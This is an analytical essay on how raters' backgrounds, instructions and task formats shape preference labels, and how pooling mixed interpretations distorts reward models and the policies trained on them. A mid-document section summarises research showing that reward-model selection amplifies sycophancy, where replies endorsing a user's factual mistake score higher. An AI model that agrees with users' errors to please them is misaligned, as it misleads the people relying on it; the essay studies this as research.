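Sceptics can accept that groups differ on average and still doubt that background tells us much about any one rater. Assuming that a group's average describes its members is the ecological fallacy, which the sociologist William Robinson described in 1950.

Suppose that 1,000 raters from each of two groups score how harmful a reply is, from 0 to 100. The first group's average is 53 and the second's is 48. Within each group, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, so about two-thirds of raters are within 25 points of their group's average. If the groups were identical, a gap of at least five points would appear by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 comparisons of this size.

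But a rater's group explains only 1% of the variance in scores. If we pick one rater at random from each group, the one from the stricter group gives the higher score just 56% of the time. Predictions based on each group's average are typically off by 25.0 points, compared with 25.1 points for guessing 50.5 for everyone.

The five-point difference can still change a label. If a score above 50 counts as harmful, about 55% of the first group and 47% of the second call the reply harmful, so a majority vote would label it harmful in the first group but not in the second. A developer who wants to predict one rater's choices should use that rater's earlier choices and ignore their group. Group averages matter somewhat when deciding where to recruit thousands of raters, but mostly for borderline replies. Changing the mix of raters from half and half to 80% from the stricter group would raise this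 reply's average score by only 1.5 points.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tests whether raters' backgrounds help predict their individual judgements. The researchers started with a model that learns to predict each person's judgements of toxic comments separately, then added components for groups of people who share a characteristic. This didn't significantly improve the predictions. The researchers concluded that differences between raters are more individual than demographic categories suggest.

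This is good evidence against using demographics as a stand-in for a person's own opinions, but weaker evidence that background has no influence. The software had already learned from each person's ratings. If being older had made someone stricter, their ratings would already have shown it, so adding their age could help little. Maurer and colleagues report that other attempts to improve predictions with demographic information have had mixed results.

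If a rater's earlier scores are only a rough guide to her next one, her age, education or any other trait can hardly predict it better. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the median rater in PRISM gave scores at least 15 points apart within 56% of the similar pairs she saw, though some of those pairs contained different replies.

### Evidence that groups agree

In a recent study of advice, different groups of raters made nearly the same choices. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 550 raters about 2,262 dilemmas that a user might bring to a chatbot. In one, the user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked her savings. For each dilemma, ten raters said which of two actions was better, one of which always showed more of a particular trait: empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness or control of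 one's emotions.

Raters from the United States and England both chose the more assertive action 49% of the time and the more empathetic one 42% of the time. Women and men were within two percentage points of each other on every trait. The largest gap between age groups was six points. The youngest raters chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, and those aged 45 to 54 chose it 41% of the time.

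These figures average over hundreds of dilemmas, so opposite differences could cancel out. For example, younger raters might favour the assertive action in 70% of dilemmas about work and 30% of dilemmas about family, while older raters do the reverse. With equal numbers of each kind of dilemma, both groups would average 50%. The study does make it unlikely that one of these groups is much more assertive or empathetic overall, a difference that a simple version of habitus would roughly predict.

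Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent PluriHarms raters were. This finding doesn't show whether background predicts which way raters lean, but it gives the third premise some support. If no group is much less consistent than the others, careless rating is a less likely explanation for differences between groups' averages.

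The low figures also come mostly from a narrow range of backgrounds. POPQUORN's raters lived in the United States, HUMAINE's in the United States and Britain, and most of Taubenfeld and colleagues' raters in the United States and England. Smart and colleagues point out that many of the people who do this work for a living are in poorer countries and judge material that comes mainly from rich ones. A study of raters in the United States can't show how much it matters whether a rater lives in Nairobi or New York.

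### Attitudes, moral outlook and particular comments

A rater's attitudes might predict her judgements better than her age or ethnicity does, because they are more directly related to those judgements. According to Maurer and colleagues' summary, Sap and colleagues (2022) found that more conservative raters gave lower toxicity scores than other raters to anti-Black statements, but higher scores to posts in African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Because these differences run in opposite directions, averaging over both kinds of post might have hidden them.

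In PluriHarms, too, raters' values affected how much weight they gave to particular harms. Raters who leaned towards authority and power reacted more strongly to sexual content, and less strongly to unfairness and harm to children, than raters who leaned towards equality and kindness. Li and colleagues caution that these broad value dimensions are hard to interpret.

Maurer and colleagues looked for links between raters' characteristics and their ratings in four large collections of English comments that people had rated for hatefulness, toxicity or offensiveness. They considered up to 19 facts about each rater and more than 300 features of each comment, such as its length and the number of slurs. Their analysis adjusted for differences in baseline ratings between comments and between raters. It also pushed small or uncertain effects towards zero, so a characteristic that dropped out of the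 analysis may still have a small effect.

In POPQUORN and Measuring Hate Speech (the collection Sachdeva and Boudol used to compare language models with people), no rater characteristic predicted scores by itself, but combinations did. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower scores than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher scores than younger ones. An analysis of age alone would have combined these opposite differences and found little effect.

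For the third collection, D3CODE, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited raters in several countries and gave them a questionnaire about moral outlook. Maurer and colleagues randomly split 4,309 of these raters into two halves and analysed each separately. How much a rater values care, meaning the protection of vulnerable people from harm, was the only characteristic that predicted ratings by itself in both halves. Roughly 40% of the effects they found linked a rater's characteristics to particular kinds of words. For example, women may give higher scores to comments with slurs about prostitution, which mostly target women.

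Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves of the rater pool, even though the two halves had similar backgrounds and rated the same comments under the same instructions. An effect involving Egyptian raters and abusive words appeared in only one half. A developer who corrected a dataset for such an effect might make the data worse.

In the fourth collection, raters' attitudes to each comment best predicted their toxicity scores. People gave lower scores to comments they were happy to see and higher scores to comments they wanted the site to remove. Maurer and colleagues suggest that such attitudes may account for more than demographics do. This is true but not very informative, because wanting a site to remove a comment is almost the same judgement as finding it toxic. A more useful finding is that having been a target of toxic comments affected ratings in combination with the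 rater's view of technology's effect on society.

Raters usually see different comments, which can create misleading links between their backgrounds and their ratings. In Measuring Hate Speech, Hindu raters seemed to react unusually to misspellings and slang. The researchers found that Hindu raters had happened to receive more comments with these features and tended to rate those comments as not hateful.

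These results give some support to the idea that social position matters as a whole, since age had opposite effects among conservatives and liberals. They give less support to Bourdieu's claim that the resulting dispositions are durable. An effect that disappears in a second sample of similar people seems unlikely to reflect a deep-seated disposition, and none of these studies followed raters for years to see how their attitudes formed. The evidence also comes from ratings of insults and abuse, where group membership is often the topic. Background may matter less when people judge which explanation of a bank form is more helpful.

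### What a group difference leaves unexplained

Even a large, stable difference between groups' ratings wouldn't show that they understood an evaluative word differently. Li and colleagues told raters to use their own values and judgement to rate how harmful prompts were. If liberals and conservatives gave different scores, they may have been following that instruction and applying different values to the same understanding of "harmful".

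A habit of choosing high numbers can also look like a difference of opinion. In POPQUORN, Black participants tended to rate the same comments as more offensive than other groups did, and in a separate task they rated the same emails as more polite. They may have been more sensitive to both offence and courtesy, or they may have used the upper part of the five-point scale more often. Asking raters to compare replies instead of scoring them avoids this problem.

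A general habit of scoring high or low can't fully explain the conservative raters' scores in Sap and colleagues' study, because they scored one type of post lower than other raters did and the other type higher. Their scores fit two explanations. They may have taken "toxic" to mean rough language, while others took it to mean contempt for a group, or they may have understood the word as everyone else did but seen less harm in the anti-Black statements.

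A test for differential item functioning could help choose between them. Measuring Hate Speech has the data for one, because its raters reported their politics and answered several questions about each comment. If conservatives and liberals agreed on whether a comment was disrespectful, dehumanising or violent but still disagreed on whether it was hate speech, they would probably be using that term differently.

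## Experiments that vary the wording or ask raters about their own experience

Researchers can choose at random which instructions each rater gets. With enough raters, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics and strictness, so a clear difference in their ratings must come from the instructions. Nobody can assign people their politics in the same way, so surveys can't show whether people's politics change how they understand a word such as "toxic".

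### Giving raters different definitions

In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) wrote three definitions for each of four terms for bias in the news, based on the academic literature. For some participants, "linguistic bias" meant loaded word choice, while for others it meant grammar that changes who seems responsible for an action, or demeaning labels. Each definition had a short and a long version. The 354 participants, all in the United States, each read six articles from a set of 300 and rated on a six-point scale how far they agreed that each article was biased.

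Linguistic bias scores averaged 3.77 with the definition about word choice, 3.40 with the one about grammar and 2.97 with the one about labels. The largest gap between definitions was about 0.3 points for gender bias and 0.2 for the other two categories. Longer definitions changed scores only for linguistic bias, raising them by about a quarter of a point. Language models' scores on the same task mostly shifted more than people's did, which matters for AI feedback.

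The definitions describe different things, so participants who followed them should have given different scores, but the experiment shows how far ratings move when people attach different meanings to one word. Raters given no definition could produce the same gaps if they settled on these meanings by themselves. A gap of 0.8 points is large compared with the group differences in POPQUORN, where Black and Asian raters differed by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

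It is small compared with the disagreement among people who had the same definition. When two of them rated the same article, their scores differed by 1.36 points on average. A definition evidently determines only part of how a rater scores, and the rest could be interpretation, values or noise.

Wessel and colleagues also report that participants' politics and attitudes to gender changed ratings by no more than 0.10 points. If that limit applies to each step of their eight-point political scale, the most liberal and most conservative participants could still differ by 0.7 points. The result also concerns people's overall scores, so it doesn't show whether conservatives and liberals responded differently to the same definition, which the third premise depends on.

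### Describing a feature or judging a violation

Two questions that seem logically equivalent can produce different answers. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented an apartment building rule against dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive. Some Mechanical Turk workers looked at photographs and said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a dog as breaking the rule if a worker ticked any feature. Other workers read the rule, said whether the dog broke it, and then gave their reasons. The researchers did the same for a dress code, a school meal policy and guidelines for online comments. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 workers judged every item under each kind of question.

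More items counted as violations when workers only described features than when they knew the rule. The difference was between 15 and 20 percentage points for dogs and meals, and under 8 points for clothes and comments. Part of this difference could come from combining three answers per item. If a worker wrongly ticks each of three absent features 10% of the time, the item counts as a violation 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). But for 11 of the 12 features, workers who knew the rule were also less likely to say that the feature was present. They seem to have been more reluctant to call a dog "large" when that would get it banned.

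The researchers tested some other explanations. A dog might be large for a flat but not for a farm, so they told a third set of workers what the descriptions were for. Those workers' answers still differed from the verdicts of workers who judged the rule. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the reasons before the verdict.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm someone. If so, the question mainly changed people's threshold for finding a violation. With a word like "large", though, it is hard to tell whether people applied a different threshold or understood the word differently. DeepMind's raters judged whether replies broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice", so they may have found fewer violations than if DeepMind had asked whether a reply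 contained financial advice.

The wording also affected models trained on the labels. Models trained on the feature descriptions were worse at predicting verdicts than models trained on verdicts, and they predicted too many violations. The loss of accuracy was comparable to corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. These models classified images and short comments, so the experiment didn't measure the effect on reward models.

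The researchers released the tasks one condition at a time instead of assigning workers to conditions at random, so the conditions may have attracted different people. That is less likely to explain the difference between conditions, because the difference remained when they controlled for age and gender, though they knew these for only some of the workers. This result doesn't show whether, for instance, women and men understood the questions differently.

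In all these settings, workers' own values could also affect their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a driving game with fixed values, in which each move loses one point, a coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. People compare two short clips of a vehicle. In one pair, the first clip ends with more points, but the second shows better decisions on the way to the goal. Someone who thinks the question is about points so far will pick the first clip, and someone who thinks it is about decisions will pick the second, even though both want the vehicle to score as highly as possible.

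When people were trained to judge in one of these ways, their choices came close to matching it. Changing only the wording of the question also moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some ways of judging and some versions of the game. The trained participants didn't consistently apply what they had learned in a new setting, perhaps because they were tired. Because the points are fixed, this is clearer evidence than the dog experiment that people who want the same outcome can answer differently because they understand the question differently. But a points system specifies much that the word "helpful" leaves undefined, so the result may not carry over to conversations.

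### Changing the screen or the format

A rater's answers can also change when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) gave 917 people in the United States the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, but randomly assigned them to five screen layouts. Some people saw both labels on one screen. Others judged each tweet for hate speech and offensive language on separate screens, or went through up to 50 tweets for one label and then repeated them for the other.

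People labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when the "hate speech" and "offensive language" labels shared a screen, and 33.5% when they first judged all their tweets for hate speech. For offensive language, the share ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%. Seeing the labels together may have led people to contrast them and reserve "hate speech" for the worst tweets, in which case the second label changed what they took "hate speech" to mean. Or people may have ticked one box and moved on to save effort. Kern and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations with their data.

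They also trained language models on the labels from each layout, and the models' predictions differed. But a model didn't predict labels from its own layout better than labels from the other layouts. One would expect that advantage if each model had learned a distinct standard of hate speech from its layout.

The experiments above did not use replies from an assistant, but Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) did in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They took 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's early data, half from the helpfulness part and half from the harmlessness part. They had 33 graduate students judge the replies for "quality", which they deliberately left undefined. Each student scored replies one at a time and, on another occasion, compared the same replies in pairs. Two students judged each pair.

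Two students made the same choice (A, B or neither) 54% of the time when the researchers converted their scores into preferences, and 59% of the time in direct comparisons. A student's own choices in the two formats matched 60% of the time, about as often as two students' choices matched within one format. The difference is larger on a measure that corrects for chance and counts A versus B as a greater disagreement than either one versus neither. On that measure, agreement was 0.50 between a student's own choices and about 0.40 between two students.

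Strong disagreement arose over mostly different pairs in the two formats, with an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the particular replies. To show this, they would also have needed students to repeat the task in the same format, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that people often change their scores even when they see the same reply again. With only two raters per pair, one student's change of mind could create or remove a disagreement.

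The researchers also compared people with language models as "annotators", but that comparison doesn't test the effect of raters' backgrounds.

### Asking raters about their own lives

Another approach keeps the question the same but changes what raters have in mind when they answer it. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue for recording a rater's situation along with her judgement. Their paper contains no experiment. It draws on feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social position affects what they know, and distinguishes between differences in how people interpret a value, how they act on it and how much priority they give it.

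One of their examples is the sentence "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems." Some people would call it hate speech, while others would call it a political opinion or an expression of frustration, because they interpret "hate speech" differently. People might also agree that the sentence is hateful but give different weight to freedom of speech.

In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), a later study led by the same researcher, 30 crowd workers judged the fairness of short texts, named the parts of their identity that felt relevant, marked the words that had influenced them and explained their reasoning. Five of them later gave interviews. The researchers report that the exercise encouraged people to take other perspectives, recognise the limits of their own and sometimes change their view. It was also emotionally taxing. The study had no comparison group,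 so it can't show whether the exercise changed the ratings, but the explanations give some idea of what workers considered when they judged fairness.

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, each of whom rated ten posts about immigration, religion or gender. The researchers chose posts that people with different experiences would plausibly read differently, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Before rating, 60 participants read a story about a local dispute and answered a language model's questions about their own lives in a chat. The software turned the chat into a short first-person account that stayed available during the task. The other 44 participants, the comparison group, went straight to the posts.

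| Measure | Recalled experience first | Went straight to the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Relevance of own identity or experience (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Variety of labels per post (entropy, in bits) | 2.05 | 1.88 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Answers that a post targeted no one | 9.3% | 15.0% |

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives a post the same label, and about 2.32 when all five labels are equally common. Disagreement was therefore high within both groups, as expected given the choice of posts.

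One possible explanation for the higher harm ratings is that participants who recalled their experience read the posts differently. The last row of the table suggests this, but each person contributed ten answers, and when the researchers compared people instead of answers, the difference in targets was far from significant (p = 0.38). Even a significant difference would show that participants interpreted the posts differently, not that they interpreted "harmful" differently. Someone who starts to read "recognizable" as a hint about race can give the post a higher score without changing her idea of harm.

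The chat may instead have changed which values people consulted. The researchers analysed 240 written explanations from 24 participants. In the group that had chatted, 51% of explanations relied on personal experience, group membership or familiarity with how people use such language, compared with 21% in the other group. Only 13% relied solely on the literal wording, compared with 41% in the other group. The chat evidently changed the reasons people gave for their ratings, but this doesn't establish that they consulted different values. A memory of discrimination could make someone see a hidden meaning in a post, widen her idea of harm or make her care more about a harm she had already noticed.

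Differences in effort are a less likely explanation. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on each post and wrote explanations of almost the same length, about 63 words. Length isn't a sensitive test of effort, though, because everyone had to write at least 50 words.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. A person who has just discussed belonging and prejudice might think she is supposed to find the posts harmful. Munir and colleagues treat the greater variety of labels as their main evidence against this, but variety can also increase when only some people respond to such a hint. If everyone would have rated a post 3 and half of them raise it to 4, both the average and the variety go up. Agreement also fell for religion and gender but rose slightly for immigration, which had more than half of the participants. An equally long chat about an unrelated memory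 would have made a better comparison.

The researchers chose half of the participants for relevant experience, such as migrants for the posts about immigration. Their harm ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the other participants. The chat raised ratings by 0.28 points among people with relevant experience and by 0.40 among those without it. With only 22 to 30 people in each combination, this difference could easily be due to chance.

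Munir and colleagues conclude that a rater's social position is more like a state that a task can activate than a fixed attribute. If larger studies confirm this, it would be hard to reconcile with Bourdieu's idea of habitus, in which dispositions affect behavior without people having to think about them. It would also help explain why demographic categories predict so little in an ordinary rating task, where nothing prompts people to think about their lives.

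### Crossing wording with background

The wording experiments show that instructions matter, but not that people from different backgrounds understand the same instruction differently. To test that, researchers have to vary the wording within each group and see whether the gap between groups changes. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites a 2022 study of this kind, in which people labelled arguments and the differences between social groups varied widely with the guidelines they followed. That fits the third premise, but guidelines can change a gap by changing what people take a word to mean or by leaving less room for their opinions. To tell these apart, an experiment also has to measure what people take the word to mean.

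Such an experiment could use the bank-account replies and similar pairs:

1. Recruit English-speaking raters in two countries, so that translation doesn't alter the word.
2. Within each country, randomly assign raters to one of three instructions. All three ask for the more helpful reply. One leaves "helpful" undefined, one defines it as more complete and one defines it as easier to act on today.
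3. Have everyone judge the same pairs, mostly ones in which the more complete reply is harder to act on.
4. Ask raters what they counted as helpful and, without using that word, which reply the assistant should send. Repeat some pairs later to measure noise.

Suppose that with no definition, raters in country 1 pick the complete reply 65% of the time and raters in country 2 pick it 50% of the time. This could be entirely a difference of meaning. Perhaps 70% of raters in country 1 take "helpful" to mean complete, compared with 40% in country 2, and in both countries people who take it that way pick the complete reply 80% of the time while everyone else picks it 30% of the time. Or both countries may understand the word in the same way, but raters in country 1 care more about completeness. The two explanations predict different results once raters have a definition:

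| Instruction | Complete reply chosen if meanings differ (country 1 / country 2) | Complete reply chosen if values differ (country 1 / country 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 65% / 50% | 65% / 50% |
| Helpful means more complete | 80% / 80% | 85% / 75% |
| Helpful means easier to act on | 30% / 30% | 37% / 24% |

The last column assumes that the definitions change everyone's choices but not the difference in priorities, measured in log-odds. However, raters might follow a definition they disagree with, which would close the gap even if the countries' values differed. The question about which reply the assistant should send is meant to detect this, using Chalmers's method of banning the disputed word.

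The researchers could also ask raters what they counted as helpful. If people who report the same meaning choose alike in both countries, differences in meaning could account for the gap. The reports may be unreliable, because someone who has just picked the list may decide afterwards that completeness mattered. Asking raters before the task could affect their choices, since a rater who has just described her idea of helpfulness may stick to it more closely. The researchers could ask half the raters before and half after, and compare the results.

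The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose raters differ in how often they pick the complete reply, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a definition closes a 15-point gap, researchers would need about 56 raters for each instruction in each country, or 336 in total, slightly fewer than Wessel and colleagues recruited. If the definition narrowed the gap by only five points, they would need about 3,000 in total. That would be expensive, but HUMAINE recruited more than seven times as many people to compare chatbots.

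## How differing interpretations combine in one reward model

Suppose such an experiment found that raters do understand "helpful" differently. The fourth premise is that these differences carry over into the single score the reward model gives each reply. A short calculation shows how that could happen.

### Two readings and one score

Suppose 60% of raters take "helpful" to mean informative. For them, the full list for the bereaved user (reply A) is 2 points better than the condolences and first step (reply B). The other 40% take it to mean supportive, and for them B is 2 points better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a gap in scores into a probability, the first group picks A 88.1% of the time and the second 11.9%.

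The reward model's input doesn't include who made each choice, so training can only fit the share of the whole pool that picks A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines this pooled share as the average of the individual raters' probabilities:

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 ≈ 0.576

A score gap of ln(0.576/0.424), or about 0.31, in favor of A predicts that A is chosen 57.6% of the time. That gap would fairly describe a rater who slightly prefers A and often picks B, but everyone in this pool has a clear preference.

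The table shows what happens when the pool changes:

| Raters' preferences | Share picking A | Fitted gap | Average of raters' own gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% favour A by 2, 40% favour B by 2 | 58% | A ahead by 0.31 | A ahead by 0.4 |
| 40% favour A by 2, 60% favour B by 2 | 42% | B ahead by 0.31 | B ahead by 0.4 |
| 60% favour A by 2, 40% favour B by 4 | 54% | A ahead by 0.14 | B ahead by 0.4 |

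A developer could move from the first row to the second by switching rating contractors. This would reverse the order of the replies without any rater changing their mind.

In the third row, the minority's preference is twice as strong, but A still wins. A rater who favours B by 2 points already picks it 88% of the time, so doubling her preference only raises that to 98%. Even if the 40% minority always picked B, A would stay ahead by 0.11.

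Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case with the same structure. A company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college admissions, using feedback from mostly well-off customers. Most of these customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Its advice gets slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money. The researchers add that giving little weight to strong feelings can also be a safeguard, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

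Whether the first row contains a mistake depends on what the developer meant. If the developer intended "helpful" to mean supportive, 60% of the raters misread it, and B should be ahead by 2. If the developer left the meaning to the raters, the pooled score is a kind of vote, and the developer has to decide whether it is fair.

### What training does with a small gap

A gap of 0.31 sounds harmless, but the policy's training can turn it into a strong habit. In an idealised version of that training, the policy's odds of writing A instead of B change like this:

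new odds = old odds × exp(gap/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Suppose the policy was equally likely to write either reply before training. With β = 1, it would end up writing A 58% of the time, the same as the share of raters' choices that went to A. With β = 0.1, the odds of A become about 22 to 1, so it writes A 96% of the time. At the same β, a unanimous pool, with a gap of 2, would lead it to write A almost 100% of the time, so users would hardly notice whether the raters had agreed. With the gap of 0.14 in the third row, it would write A 81% of the time.

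The starting point matters too. If the policy originally wrote A only 1% of the time, a gap of 0.31 raises that to 18%.

Some developers skip this kind of training and have the model write several drafts, then return the one with the highest score. The size of the gap between A's and B's scores then no longer matters. If half of all drafts resemble A and half resemble B, the best of four will resemble A unless all four resemble B, so the returned draft resembles A 94% of the time whether A leads by 0.31 or by 3.

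Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied the same mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, for raters who favour replies that agree with the user. They proved that, under ideal conditions, this preference gives agreeing replies a higher average score, and that light training then makes the policy agree more often. The conditions include unlimited data and exact optimisation, which no real project has.

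They also tested part of this on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of drafts made agreement with the user's mistake more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

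This is good evidence that selecting replies with a reward model magnifies the model's biases in either direction. It is weaker evidence about where those biases come from, because the researchers didn't trace the scores back to raters. They also produced the replies by instructing a model to endorse or correct the mistake, so the two sets of replies may have differed in tone as well as accuracy.

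The two-reply calculation is limited because real replies differ in many ways at once. If A contained an error that lowered its score by a full point, it would score below B despite its original lead of 0.31. A mixture of readings therefore matters most when the replies are otherwise about equally good. But the same slight preference for lists can apply to thousands of prompts, and training pushes the model toward lists on each of them.

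### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two replies, pooling can even reverse a majority's choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when preferences depend on hidden context, such as a rater's identity, the fitted scores rank replies by their Borda counts. In this voting rule, a reply's score is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another reply.

The proof assumes a fixed, finite set of replies and unlimited rater comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, with every pair equally likely. It also assumes that the score function can give any reply any value, and that training includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

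To see the effect, add a reply C, which offers the bereaved user warm condolences and no practical help. The 60% who want information rank the replies A, B, C. The 40% who want support rank them B, C, A. For simplicity, suppose that nobody ever departs from her ranking:

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full list) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
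| B (condolences and first step) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (condolences only) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the other replies with 60% of the vote, but B has the higher average vote share because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted scores therefore put B ahead of A by 0.31, whereas they would put A ahead by 0.41 if raters had compared only A and B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of voting theory in machine learning, treats this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head.

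The order of A and B therefore depends on which other replies raters saw. If the data contained two near-copies of C instead of one, B's average would rise to 80% while A's stayed at 60%. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard method is sensitive to near-duplicates in general. Near-duplicates are probably common, because language models write most of the replies that raters compare, and a model that tends to console people will produce many versions of C.

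The comparison with voting is only approximate. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes, citing Dai and Fleisig, an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a model can write an enormous range of replies, and the model itself changes while developers collect the data. In practice, a reward model also has to score replies that no rater has compared, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

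Not every difference between raters distorts the order of replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fitted scores follow the average of raters' own scores if raters' deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every reply, provided the distribution isn't too unusual. Momentary lapses of judgement might meet these conditions. Different readings of "helpful" don't, because a rater who wants information scores every complete reply above the average and every reply that only consoles below it.

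The same researchers ran an experiment that comes close to deliberately mixing two interpretations. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's early data, one on the harm part, and a third on both, without labelling which part each choice came from. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
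|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harm only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model fell between the other two on both measures, a compromise that no rater had been asked to apply. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who interpret one instruction differently may also be judging by different objectives, and that nobody records which objective each rater used. The parallel is imperfect because raters judged harm mostly in conversations where they had tried to provoke it, so the prompts partly indicated which standard applied. If two raters read "helpful" differently when judging the same prompt, the data doesn't show which reading each rater used.

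### Whether errors average out

Some errors from individual raters' quirks cancel out in a large enough dataset. If 100 raters from the earlier pool, where A's expected share is 57.6%, each judge A and B once, the observed share will usually fall within about five percentage points of that figure, and B has roughly a 5% chance of getting more votes. With 10,000 raters, the share will usually fall within half a point, and B has no realistic chance of getting more votes.

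Adding raters reduces sampling error, but it doesn't change the share the data converges to. If the developer meant "supportive", a larger pool only makes the wrong reply more certain to come out ahead. Opposite misreadings can cancel only if they are equally common and equally strong. Even then, A and B would be tied, although the developer wanted B ahead by 2.

More choices of the same kind also can't show what sort of pool produced them. Here are three pools in which A's share is about 58%:

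- Everyone favours A by 0.31.
- 60% favour A by 2 and 40% favour B by 2.
- 60% favour A by 3.1 and 40% favour B by 6.

The average rater favours A in the first two pools and B, by about half a point, in the third. Since the choices look the same in all three pools, any method that learns only from them must give the pools the same scores. Procaccia and colleagues proved more generally that, even with only two raters and two replies, no method can guarantee scores close to the raters' average, however many choices it learns from. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) suggests using the time raters take to choose, based on a model from psychology in which people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Response times might distinguish the first pool, where everyone hesitates, from the other two.

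A large number of judgements can also be misleading if only a few people made them. About 20 raters produced most of Anthropic's early data. If 20 raters are drawn at random from a population in which 60% read "helpful" as informative and the rest read it as supportive, there is about a 13% chance that most of the 20 read it as supportive. A supportive majority would reverse the order of A and B even if each rater judged thousands of pairs, because each rater applies the same reading to every pair.

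Uneven attention can make a reward model rank replies wrongly even when nobody misreads the instructions. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes three replies where most raters favour the better reply in every pair, yet the fitted scores put the second-best reply first. Suppose raters compare the second-best and worst replies closely and pick the better one 95% of the time. They skim the other two pairs, so the best reply beats the second-best only 52% of the time and the worst only 55% of the time. The best reply then wins 53.5% of its comparisons on average, against 71.5% for the second-best. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because raters would keep skimming the same pairs.

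### Errors that raters share

Errors also fail to cancel when the same conditions affect many raters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that distressing rating work may have this effect by changing raters' state, meaning their mood, attention and self-control while they work. They suggest that raters under long strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. A rater who has spent the week reading about abuse and self-harm might then pick reply B for the bereaved user, even if she would have picked A a month earlier.

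In their model, if a fraction f of judgements come from raters in such a state, and the state raises the chance of picking B by δ, then B's share of the judgements rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, the rise is 3 points. If the two replies would otherwise tie, this makes B's reward 0.12 higher. By the earlier formula with β = 0.1, a policy that was equally likely to write either reply would end up writing B 77% of the time.

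A separate problem is that raters who work under the same conditions tend to err together, which makes a large workforce less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk borrow a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of raters = N ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of raters, n is the number in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between raters in the same group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of just 0.1, the effective sample size is 48. The estimate of B's share is then accurate to within about 7 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 if raters were independent. The correlation makes the 3-point shift harder to measure but doesn't cause it, since the shift would occur even with independent raters.

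So far this is only a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have collected no data and call their numbers illustrative. The correlation among raters of this kind is unknown, and most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing replies. The most direct of their five predictions is that raters' preference for unconditional comfort grows with the amount of disturbing material they have seen, but only companies have the records to check it. Their planned pilot study would compare three training stages of one open model on 200 prompts. It would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but not whether raters' distress affects models.

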